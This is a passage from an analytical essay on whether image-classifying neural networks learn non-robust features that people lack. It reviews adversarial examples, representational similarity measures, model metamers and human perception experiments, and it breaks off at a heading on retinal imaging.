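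Superposition explains the relabelling experiment less well. In that experiment, networks learned to recognise real deer from altered pictures of cats. If an attack only activated unrelated features, a new network would learn to identify deer by slightly stronger ship features and slightly weaker horse features, which would be useless on real photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are themselves useful, but they don't test this explanation. The formula partly supports it, because part of the attack always goes into genuine evidence for the target class (the 0.7 units in the example). But with fixed relabelling, the new network also sees a complete cat in every picture labelled "deer". Useful non-robust features would explain why it so often relies on the faint evidence for deer instead of the obvious rule about cats, which superposition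 leaves unexplained.

Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary, and in some of their image classifiers it explains little. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack on one class would affect the others, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Strong regularisation, which keeps a network's weights small, brought the correlation back up to 0.79 without a narrow layer, because it led the network to use only about six dimensions. Interference in earlier layers, which these measurements don't cover, might account for the attacks that the overlaps don't explain. If it doesn't, some of those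 attacks presumably exploit useful non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

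## Comparisons of what networks and brains represent

If networks share many concepts that people lack, researchers should be able to find activity that recurs across networks but has no counterpart in human brains. Relabelling experiments and attacks mainly reveal features that affect a network's labels. Researchers can search more broadly by showing the same photographs to many networks and people, recording the responses and working out which parts match.

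### How researchers compare two representations

In this work, a representation is the activity that an image produces in one layer of a network or one region of a brain. Researchers show two systems the same images and record each system's responses in a table, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron or, in a brain scan, each small block of tissue. They can't compare the tables column by column, because the fifth neuron in one network has no particular relation to the fifth neuron in another.

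One solution is to compare how each system groups the images. If both respond to a dog much as they respond to a wolf, but quite differently to a bus, they organise these pictures in the same way, even if their individual neurons behave differently. Representational similarity analysis, a standard method in neuroscience, relies on this idea, as does centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is popular in machine learning and gives a score from 0 to 1. Another solution is to predict each column of one table from a weighted sum of the columns of the other, then check the predictions on images that weren't used to set the weights.

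Two systems can get a high similarity score while relying on different cues. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, point out that similarity measures miss differences in the input features two networks use if the resulting representations are alike. Suppose one network recognises dogs by their ears and another by a faint texture. Ears and texture occur together in ordinary photographs, so both networks respond strongly to the same pictures and get a high score. The score is evidence of a shared concept, but it doesn't show whether either network uses the cues people use.

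A high score also doesn't show that two systems divide the world into the same units. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) note in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that common measures disregard what individual neurons respond to. If one system tracked a gear's speed and temperature separately and another tracked two suitable mixtures of them, they could get a perfect CKA score. CKA therefore can't test subclaim 1b, which rules out such mixtures.

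CKA also gives most weight to whatever varies most. If $R$ and $R'$ are the two tables, adjusted so that every column averages zero, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^{\mathsf T}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\mathsf T}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\mathsf T}R'\|_F}.$$

The numerator sums the squared covariances between every column of one table and every column of the other. The denominator scales the total so that identical tables score 1. If two networks share one strong dimension with a standard deviation of 10, and each also has 100 faint dimensions of its own with a standard deviation of 1, their score is $100^2/(100^2+100\times1^2)$, or about 0.99. If they shared the faint dimensions as well, it would be 1. Likewise, if a network had a hundred faint features that a brain lacks, the score could fall by at most about a hundredth of a point.

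However, a pattern that is faint in the pixels can be strong inside the network. A classifier that relies on a faint texture has to amplify it, and the one in the snout-length example did so by giving the texture 40 times the weight. The features that matter most for classification may therefore be strong enough in later layers to affect the score.

### Dimensions that networks and brains share

The most direct search for structure that networks share and people lack comes from Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They took the activity in each layer of a network and divided it into its principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of activity ordered by how much they vary. They then gave each of these dimensions two scores:

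- Universality is how well one can predict the dimension from the activity of other networks. Chen and Bonner computed a correlation for each of the other networks and took the median.
- Brain similarity is how well one can predict the dimension from brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. They averaged the correlations over eight people, each of whom had seen the same 872 photographs.

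| Set of networks | Dimensions | Correlation between universality and brain similarity | Same, controlling for the component's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 networks with different random starting points | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 different training tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained networks | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The missing-concept reading predicts many dimensions with high universality and low brain similarity. In the trained networks, most dimensions scored low on both measures, so they were specific to one network and absent from the brain. The few highly universal dimensions had exceptionally high brain similarity.

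The untrained networks help check the method. Photographs passing through random filters produce some of the same patterns in every network, such as coarse differences between light and dark areas. These dimensions were universal but much less similar to the brain than those of trained networks. The high correlation in the table's last row means that brain similarity rises steadily with universality, but it does not mean that the similarity is high. The method can therefore detect dimensions that networks share and brains largely lack, and it found no comparable set of them in the trained networks.

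The shared dimensions also seem to match familiar categories. Chen and Bonner examined the 100 most universal dimensions from a late layer of the networks with different tasks and found that these dimensions grouped photographs of people, animals, food and sports. The groupings correlated at 0.37 with the similarity of captions that people had written for the photographs. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the correlation was zero.

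A short LessWrong post about the paper, also titled *universal dimensions of visual representation*, calls the result "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Other data offer some support. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared networks with recordings from two macaques. Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted both activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects ($r=0.74$), and human judgements about sets of three objects ($r=0.76$).

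The match between networks and people is still approximate. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) derived the main dimensions behind people's judgements of how similar objects are and compared them with those of an image classifier. The human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, while the network's mostly concerned appearance. Since many of the network's dimensions still made sense to people, this difference is weak evidence for alien concepts.

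Chen and Bonner's result also counts against the resolution reading, which likewise predicts features that networks share and brains don't respond to. But they warn that universality is always relative to a set of networks, which limits how far the result generalises. For example, a count of red pixels would be universal among networks trained to count them. Their own networks are conventional ones trained on natural images. In a preliminary test, though, networks trained on quite different collections, such as faces and large-scale places, also shared dimensions that resembled the brain's.

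### How a shared faint feature could escape these measures

Chen and Bonner also cut each network down to its 10 or 5 most universal dimensions and repeated a conventional representational similarity analysis. The trained networks' similarity to the brain rose slightly. They conclude that the universal dimensions account for most of the similarity. The conventional score therefore hardly depends on the remaining dimensions, so it can't show whether they include features that people lack.

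Scoring each dimension separately is better, because a correlation doesn't depend on how much the dimension varies. But separate scoring can miss a feature that is spread over many components, as Goh's sum of weak patterns might be. Suppose a network's feature is the sum of 100 uncorrelated components that vary equally, and a second network shares the feature but nothing else about the components. Predictions of each component from the second network would then have a correlation of only 0.1 with the component. All 100 would look private, although the networks share their sum perfectly. Chen and Bonner accept that another way of dividing up the activity might reveal more universality.

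The brain data have a similar problem. According to *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, the brain's responses to natural scenes are spread over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and different people share these dimensions. The paper argues that methods focused on the few most prominent dimensions have missed most of this information. People's brains may therefore contain faint dimensions that match the networks' faint features, and a comparison that overlooks faint dimensions can't rule this out. Such a match would undermine both the missing-concept and resolution readings.

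A non-robust feature could also be part of a dimension with high scores on both measures, as in the example of the ears and the texture. This would hide a difference in cues but not a difference in concepts, so it is less of a problem for researchers looking for missing concepts. To find out whether the faint or the visible pattern drives the response, researchers need pictures that contain one without the other.

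### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the images that a network accepts as examples of a concept, including ones nobody would photograph. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as cats, as every possible image that it assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To draw a sample from this set, they did the following:

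1. They started with an image of random noise.
2. They changed the pixels in the direction that most increased the network's confidence that the image was a cat.
3. They reset any pixel that had gone outside the allowed range of brightness.
4. They repeated the last two steps until the confidence passed 90%.

They then used many such samples to estimate how many dimensions the set occupies. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

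$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$th of a set of uncorrelated directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions, the ratio is 3. If the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the other two, the ratio is only about 1.04.

To represent the human version of each concept, they measured natural photographs of the class in the same way.

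| Network and images | Numbers in each image | Dimensions of natural photographs | Dimensions of images the network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| Standard classifier, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
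| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms, larger images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

If each additional dimension only doubled the number of possible images, 3,050 additional dimensions would multiply the number by $2^{3{,}050}$. This is why Salvatore and colleagues call the misalignment exponential. They argue that the misalignment explains adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of the space of images must come close to every photograph.

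A second measure of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives smaller numbers but supports the same conclusion. It is at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 20 for photographs.

However, the sizes in the table depend heavily on the sampling method. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions, and a standard network becomes confident after so little change to the noise that the finished samples are still nearly as varied. Sampling the network's set from photographs it confidently labels as cats would presumably give an estimate of about 10, the same as the human figure.

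The human figure is probably too low as well, since Salvatore and colleagues didn't ask people which images they would accept. People recognise cats in drawings and grainy photographs, so the set of images they accept as cats extends beyond clean photographs. But most of the network's samples look like pure noise, so networks almost certainly accept with confidence a vast number of images that people wouldn't.

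Across 18 networks, the sets became gradually smaller as resistance to attacks increased. Moderate robustness wasn't enough to make the samples recognisable to people, as in one network that classified 43% of the test images correctly under attack but had sets with at least 1,397 dimensions. In a network that classified 71% correctly, some samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer, and their sets had 140, 133 and 80 dimensions respectively.

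A very large set of accepted images doesn't mean that a network has many concepts. Suppose a program labels an image "day" whenever its average brightness is above a certain level. Any bright enough pattern of pixels qualifies, so the accepted images occupy nearly every available dimension. Yet the program uses only one feature, brightness, which people also have. The number of dimensions measures how much a network ignores, while the missing-concept reading is about what it has learned.

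A control with CLIP supports this interpretation. Salvatore and colleagues gave the model a string of random letters instead of a description, and the set of matching images was as large as the set for a real description such as "a photo of a bedroom". The excess therefore can't be due to a rich concept of bedrooms that people lack.

Salvatore and colleagues think that reliance on non-robust features does not fully explain their results, because robust networks compress the entire set instead of just ignoring certain features. But the two accounts seem compatible. If a faint pattern is enough for a network to classify an image as a cat, the network will classify almost any image with that pattern added as a cat. Training it to require a cat's visible shape as well would shrink the set.

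This work didn't test whether different networks accept the same images. Two networks' sets of accepted images could have similar numbers of dimensions without overlapping, just as two separate rooms are both three-dimensional. A simple test would be to show the noise-like samples made for one network to others with different architectures. The excess would be shared if the others confidently gave the same label, and specific to each network if they didn't.

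### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Experiments on model metamers come close to this test. In human vision, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same, such as a pure yellow light and the right mixture of red and green. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks. They started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image. All the later layers then responded in the same way, so the network gave both images the same label.

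About 20 people in each experiment sorted these images into 16 categories. They recognised the images made from early layers, but for the latest layers their accuracy fell almost to the roughly 6% expected from guessing, and the images often looked like noise. This happened with ten standard networks, five of which were trained on larger datasets, and with networks trained without labels. It also happened with speech-recognition networks, whose metamers people could no longer understand.

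Three of the networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain activity. A network can therefore predict the brain's responses to ordinary photographs well and still treat noise as equivalent to a picture of a dog. The prediction scores are compatible with the metamer results because the two tests use different images.

An image made to match a network's late layers, called a metamer, has to contain whatever that network uses, so other networks should recognise it too if they use the same features. Feather and colleagues found that people's ability to recognise a network's metamers correlated closely with other networks' ability to do so. They infer that much of the discrepancy between a network and humans is specific to that network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also found that metamers made from the late layers of standard networks were poorly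 recognised by other networks.

This is a problem for the missing-concept reading, on which such an image should be meaningless to people but clear to other networks. Two networks may still share something even if the second fails to recognise the image, since the noise may also contain patterns that push the second network towards another label. Attacks that transfer between networks show that they do share something, but it seems small compared with what is private to each.

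Making metamers for several networks at once gives a more specific test, because an image that has to match the responses of all the networks can't depend on what is peculiar to one. If the networks shared much structure that people lack, the image could still look like noise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) made such images by switching between networks every few steps of the search. With suitable settings, the images looked natural and people could recognise them, whereas late-layer metamers for single networks remained unrecognisable.

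This suggests that people see most of the structure these networks share. But there may be noise-like images that would satisfy all the networks and that the search didn't find. The search method clearly matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* used a gradient-free search for images far from the original. Other networks recognised these images much more often than ordinary metamers, even when the images came from the late layers of a standard network. Ordinary metamers may therefore make each network look more peculiar than it is.

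### Whether robust networks are more alike

Klabunde and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Jones and colleagues, which found that adversarially trained networks with different architectures had highly similar representations on ImageNet and relied on similar input features, but standard networks did not. If non-robust features made up a large part of what networks share, removing them should have made the networks less alike.

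*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reached a similar result by measuring how much networks ignore the same changes to an image. On CIFAR-10, standard networks with related architectures ignored many of the same changes. After adversarial training, networks with unrelated architectures did too. Research on adversarial attacks also suggests that what standard networks learn depends a good deal on their architecture. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures and found that changing the architecture affected how well attacks transferred between networks more than changing the random starting point did.

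Klabunde and colleagues repeated the 2022 work with four similarity measures and three datasets. They used ordinary photographs and "inverted" images, made with the method Li and colleagues used to put a dog's features into a photograph of a ship. An inverted image contains mainly the features used by the network it was made with, so a network that depends on different features should respond to it differently.

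More robust networks were more alike on inverted images in all three datasets. On ordinary photographs, this trend was clear only for ImageNet, while three of the four measures showed no significant trend for CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. The claim that robust networks converge therefore holds more reliably for the features they use than for their overall representation of a photograph.

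As robustness increased, pairs of networks agreed less often on how to label ordinary photographs, and differences in accuracy were too small to explain this. On most measures, robust networks had slightly more similar representations of the photographs they disagreed about than of those they agreed about. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of each robust network and trained only that layer, agreement rose above the level of standard networks, though accuracy fell. Most of the disagreement seems to come from how networks turn features into labels.

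These results favour a version of the hypothesis in which the shared features are the visible ones. But adversarial training, like McDougall's remedy, builds in human expectations, because it makes every network ignore small changes that people don't notice. Some agreement would therefore follow even if the world had no natural abstractions.

Robustness and human recognisability are also less closely related than their overall correlation suggests. Over 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between resistance to attacks and how often people recognised the networks' metamers. Most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified networks that resisted attacks equally well. One was designed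 to avoid distortion when it reduces an image's resolution, and the other had filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often. Adversarial training makes a network's features more recognisable, but not simply by making them harder to attack.

### Whether larger networks converge

The networks in most of these comparisons are small by current standards. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks converge as they grow. Klabunde and colleagues summarise the finding as representations becoming more similar, especially when networks are larger or learn several tasks. If this trend continues, it supports the unique version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which more capable systems should agree more with one another and with people.

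Huh and colleagues also point to similarities between networks and brains. They suggest these may arise because both face similar tasks and data, and must efficiently extract the underlying structure of images and sounds. They cite evidence that networks trained without human labels still represent as similar the images that people think look alike, which makes it less likely that labels alone explain the match. But Harwood could accept most of this explanation, because he attributes convergence to such similarities in tasks and data.

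Growing similarity also doesn't show what happens to non-robust features. Larger networks could converge by replacing these features with visible ones, as McDougall's valley of confused abstractions would suggest, or by learning the same non-robust features more reliably, which would support the missing-concept reading. A measure that mostly reflects large-variance structure would rise in the first case and might barely change in the second.

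The few direct tests of networks with more varied training don't show the problem disappearing. People couldn't recognise the late-layer metamers of networks trained on larger datasets, and CLIP, which was trained on a large collection of images and text, classified noise as a photograph of a bedroom. Neither test varied only network size, so they can't establish a trend. To do that, researchers could train networks of different sizes on the same photographs, make metamers for each, and check whether people and other networks recognise the larger networks' metamers more often. If only the other networks did, the larger networks would be converging on features that people lack.

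## Tests of whether people respond to the same features

All three readings assume that people don't respond to the non-robust features that networks share. Researchers can test this by altering pictures in ways that change a network's output and checking whether people's answers change too. People might use a feature weakly, detect it without using it, or not detect it at all.

| Result | Missing-concept reading | Resolution reading | Redundancy reading |
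|---|---|---|---|
| People use the feature weakly | Undercut, because people have the feature and only rely on it less | Weakened, because the feature gets past the human eye | Still possible, but it now has to explain why people share the feature too |
| People detect the feature but don't use it | Still possible, if people can't learn what the feature indicates | Undercut, because eyesight isn't the obstacle | Still possible |
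| People don't register the feature | Untested, because people have had no chance to learn the feature | Supported, if people can use the feature once an instrument shows it to them | Still possible |

### Little weight or none

Researchers can easily mistake a small weight for no weight. In the earlier example with snout length and a faint texture, the best classifier gave snout length a weight of 1 and the texture a weight of 40. Suppose a person also gives snout length a weight of 1 but gives the texture a weight of only 0.1. An average dog then scores $1\times1+0.1\times0.1=1.01$. An adversary who reduces the texture by 0.2 lowers the score to 0.99, so the person still sees a dog. A researcher who asked only for the animal's name would conclude that people ignore the texture.

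Now suppose the person sees both pictures and has to say which one looks more like a dog. The snout is the same in both, so only the texture can affect the choice. If the person's impression of each picture also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3, they will choose the unaltered one about 52% of the time. Someone who lacked the feature would choose it 50% of the time. An experiment can tell these two people apart with several thousand choices.

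### Brief glimpses and side-by-side choices

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues reduced the influence of a picture's visible content by showing it briefly. They asked 38 people to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by noise patterns to interrupt further processing. They altered the pictures to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. For most of the pictures, they changed the colour values by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. People could notice a change of this size, but it generally didn't fool anyone who had time to look.

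Any disturbance might cause mistakes in such a short time, so the researchers also turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped alterations hardly affected the networks, and people made fewer mistakes with them than with the upright ones. In another condition, the changes were slightly larger, at up to 40 levels, and both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures, people chose the alteration's target class more than half the time. Poorer image quality can't explain this, because it wouldn't make an aeroplane look more like a dog than like a cat.

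In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data on mistakes and put the difference between the two kinds of alteration at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then ran three new experiments without the time limit, each with almost 400 people. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The largest change to any colour value was between 2 and 16 levels.

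The experiments differed in what people compared:

- Both versions of a cat picture might have been altered, one to look more like a cat to the networks and the other less. People chose the first version 53% to 55% of the time, averaged over all sizes of change.
- One version of a picture of something else was altered towards "cat", and the other contained the mirror image of the same alteration. People chose the first version 55% to 57% of the time.
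- One version was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some questions asked which looked more like a cat and others which looked more like a truck. People gave the answer the networks predicted 55% to 57% of the time.

Sharpening or blurring might explain the result with cat pictures. In the mirror-image experiment, the altered version looked more distorted, although a further control suggested that people weren't choosing on that basis. Neither explanation works for the cat-and-truck comparison, because people's answers to the same pair of pictures depended on the question. Changes of just 2 levels still had a reliable effect in that comparison. People gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the alterations gave it 85.3% of the time.

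If both figures came from comparing evidence against bell-curve noise, as in the snout example, the network's evidence would be about 20 times as strong as people's, relative to the noise. Inattention would account for some of the gap. An average of 52% could also arise if people always followed the alteration on 4% of the pictures and guessed on the rest. Veerabadran and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cat-and-truck experiment and found no sign that a few pictures were responsible for the effect.

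An average can also hide differences between people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that images on the boundary between a network's categories will look different to different people, and reports matching networks to this variation using limited behavioural data. A similar analysis of small alterations could show whether nearly everyone gives the features a little weight or a few people give them a lot.

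### Odd pictures that people can see

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used pictures that networks label confidently but that look to people like abstract patterns, static or oddly altered objects. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, most of whom had to guess the network's label. One picture was a round golden blob that a network called a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they had 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

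Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88% is the share of people who matched the network on at least 2 of the 48 pictures, not the share of answers that matched. Blindfolded people would score 45% by the same method. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. For 21 of the pictures, agreement was no better than chance.

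Dujmović and colleagues also suspected that people were using colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely labels. The network had labelled one picture, which contained a glowing orange curve, "volcano". They offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, all of which can contain such a curve. Across ten pictures with similarly plausible alternatives, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. When they generated new pictures that looked like static, people did no better than chance on any of them.

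Another of their experiments fits the missing-concept reading better. It used pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When the answer choices included plausible alternatives, two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more often than they agreed with the networks, so they weren't simply guessing.

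But Dujmović and colleagues had picked the alternatives because they resembled something visible in the picture, which gave people a good reason to choose them. With random alternatives, people again matched the networks more often than chance. The pictures also look nothing like photographs. A network may label them confidently because it ignores so much, like the program that labels any bright image "day", and not because it has a concept people lack.

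Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they attribute this to the limits of eyesight and screens. In many versions of that picture, the change is too small to alter a single pixel on a monitor. A viewer would then receive exactly the same light from the original and the altered picture, so their failure to see a difference isn't evidence about their concepts.

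Dujmović and colleagues argue that acuity can't be the main reason people and networks disagree. The same method produced some pictures that people could decipher and others they couldn't, and networks also make mistakes when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle. They conclude that networks often rely on features that people "can see but ignore". This seems right for the visible patterns they tested, and it counts against the resolution reading there. But acuity may still matter when the change is only a level or two.

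If people can see a pattern but don't use it, it matters whether they could learn to use it. In the experiment with static, Zhou and Firestone's participants improved over eight trials, which the researchers take as a hint that training might help. But the same eight pictures were on screen throughout, and participants had to match a different label to a picture on each trial, so they could have improved by ruling out pictures they had already used.

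### Alterations made with robust networks

In the experiments described so far, most of the alterations came from standard networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared these with alterations made using adversarially trained networks. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose from nine kinds of animal. The largest alterations in the main comparison had a Euclidean size of 30, which is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20 levels. This is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs in the collection.

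Gaziv and colleagues altered pictures of animals using a network trained to resist changes of size 3, and about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Alterations of the same size from a standard network barely affected people's answers, and blending in a photograph of the target animal also had little effect. Follow-up experiments found similar effects for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain them.

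*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this as a sign that robust networks see nearly the same animals as people do. The largest alterations could have a less striking explanation. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, cite work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that a change of size 20 or more is enough to paste another object into a picture. A network with a budget of 30 could therefore simply draw part of a bird on a dog, which people would recognise.

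Blending in a whole photograph doesn't rule this out, because it spreads the change thinly instead of concentrating it where it matters. But people started choosing the target animal more than 10% of the time at a size of 9. The standard network's alterations never reached that rate, even at a size of 30.

The weak effect of the standard network is compatible with what Veerabadran and colleagues found. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to name the animal, so the visible dog could outweigh the alteration. When people instead choose between two versions of one picture, both show the dog, so it can't favor either version. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that people made few mistakes when classifying single pictures with changes of 16 levels. If people do use the standard network's features, they must give them little weight.

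### Neurons in the visual cortex

Information might reach the brain without affecting what people say they see. Guo and colleagues looked for such information in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They recorded from 21 sites while the monkey looked at ordinary and altered pictures, then used the recordings to improve a network model of the sites. They used the improved model to produce stronger alterations for the next session, and repeated this process over six days.

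To compare sites in the brain with units in a network, the researchers divided each change in activity by how much that site or unit normally varied from picture to picture. The brain sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than the units of adversarially trained networks. The measured sensitivity of the brain sites is a minimum, because the researchers had only an approximate model of the brain and may have missed more effective alterations.

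A change of size 2.5, or less than 2 levels per colour value if spread evenly, made a typical site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. The sites responded even to changes of size 1. In a separate test, 50 people tried to tell whether two pictures, each shown for 100 milliseconds, were identical. They were right 51% of the time when the pictures differed by a change of size 1, compared with 97.4% when the pictures were obviously different.

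These results suggest that changes too faint for people to report can reach a late stage of vision. If so, failing to notice a feature doesn't show that the visual system never registered it, which weakens the resolution reading. Guo and colleagues suggest that a population of neurons, or some later area, may correct for the disturbance. They also consider that primates' object recognition may be less robust than people assume. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends this research from individual sites to populations.

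Guo and colleagues designed their alterations for particular brain sites, using a model that started out as an adversarially trained network, so their experiment doesn't show that the brain responds to the features that standard networks share. A 2019 brain-scanning study by Han and colleagues is more relevant. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, it found that the early visual cortex represents adversarial alterations differently from random noise. This suggests that the brain registers some of the pattern, but not that people use it to recognise anything.

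### Whether people were responding to non-robust features

The features at issue are non-robust, but an alteration can also contain faint traces of robust features, as Goh's work on leakage showed, so we can't tell from people's choices alone which feature the adversary changed. In the snout example, reducing the texture by 0.2 lowered the person's score by 0.02. Snout length has ten times the weight of texture, so shortening the snout by 0.02 would lower the score by the same amount, and the person would again choose the unaltered picture 52% of the time.

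Two findings suggest that robust features played a part. Elsayed and colleagues tested their alterations on two networks they hadn't attacked, one of them adversarially trained, and the alterations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time. The adversarially trained network may have been trained to resist only smaller changes, so its failure isn't conclusive. Elsayed and colleagues also noticed that the alterations often disrupted or strengthened the edges of objects, which are part of their visible shape.

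Veerabadran and colleagues' method of altering pictures may also have favoured robust features. They attacked several networks at once, which excludes most quirks of individual networks, and designed the alterations to work even after the picture was rotated, shifted or shrunk. Very fine patterns would tend not to survive shrinking. This precaution was sensible because participants had different screens, but it made the experiment a less direct test of the most fragile features.

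Veerabadran and colleagues also asked 396 people to choose between image alterations made by two kinds of network. Convolutional networks process an image in small neighbourhoods, while self-attention networks can compare distant parts directly and tend to rely more on shape. People chose the self-attention networks' version as the better example of the target class 60% to 63% of the time. The self-attention networks' alterations contained more edges, and people preferred an alteration more strongly when it had more edges than the other. But the correlation was only 0.16, so edges don't explain most of the variation in people's choices.

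Researchers could separate the two kinds of feature by finding alterations that change a standard network's answer but barely change the scores of several robust networks, then repeating the side-by-side experiment with those alterations. If people still favoured the predicted picture, they would probably be responding to non-robust features. If the effect disappeared, the earlier results would show only that people are sensitive to faint versions of features they were already known to use, and would not count against the assumption behind the three readings.

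### What a small effect can establish

Dujmović and colleagues play down the result of Elsayed and colleagues because people's accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks misclassified the same kind of picture with high confidence. This difference is a good reason not to treat these networks as models of human vision. It matters less for the missing-concept reading, on which people lack something that the networks have. If the features that influenced people's answers were non-robust, even a reliable 52% would show that people don't lack them altogether, and that the features work as cues to concepts people already have, such as cats or trucks.

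However, an alteration may contain dozens of features, and people might respond to only one of them. If people used the same features as networks but gave them all less weight, the pictures that affected networks most should also affect people most. Veerabadran and colleagues found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.29 between the effects on networks and on people. The true correlations may be higher, because each pair of pictures received only about 24 human judgements. With so few, chance alone would shift the result for a typical pair by about 10 percentage points, more than the average effect of the alterations. Many more judgements per pair would show whether the correlation is really that weak.

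A difference in how heavily people and networks weight the same features would be fairly harmless to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because its universality claim is about which abstractions systems learn, not how much they rely on each cue. But a detectable influence on people's choices isn't enough to establish a shared feature, since a large enough experiment might detect some influence from almost any pattern. Nakkiran's alterations, which fool one network and almost no others, would make a useful comparison. If they influenced people's choices as much as alterations that transfer between networks, the small effects would be no evidence that people share the networks' common features.

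## Real signals that machines found and people had not seen

The clearest cases of features that people had missed entirely come from medical imaging, where neural networks have predicted facts about patients from images in which specialists saw no sign of those facts. These cases support the resolution reading only if the features are real structure in the body rather than by-products of the imaging process. Subclaim 1c also predicts that people can learn a real feature once an instrument or a teacher reveals it, as they learned to use infrared light and radio waves.

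### Sex from photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They don't learn to tell men's retinas from women's, but in 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) says the network was trained on about 1.8 million photographs and had an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen man's photograph as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman's, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1.

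Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had replicated the result. Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then reported an AUC of 0.93. Their network correctly classified 86.5% of photographs from the collection it was trained on, but only 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital.

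At the hospital, the network was still correct for 85.4% of healthy eyes, so this drop may not mean that it relied on something peculiar to the first collection. It was correct for only 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit that gives us our sharpest vision. The network therefore seems to rely partly on the fovea, though 252 photographs are a small sample.

### Teaching people the signs

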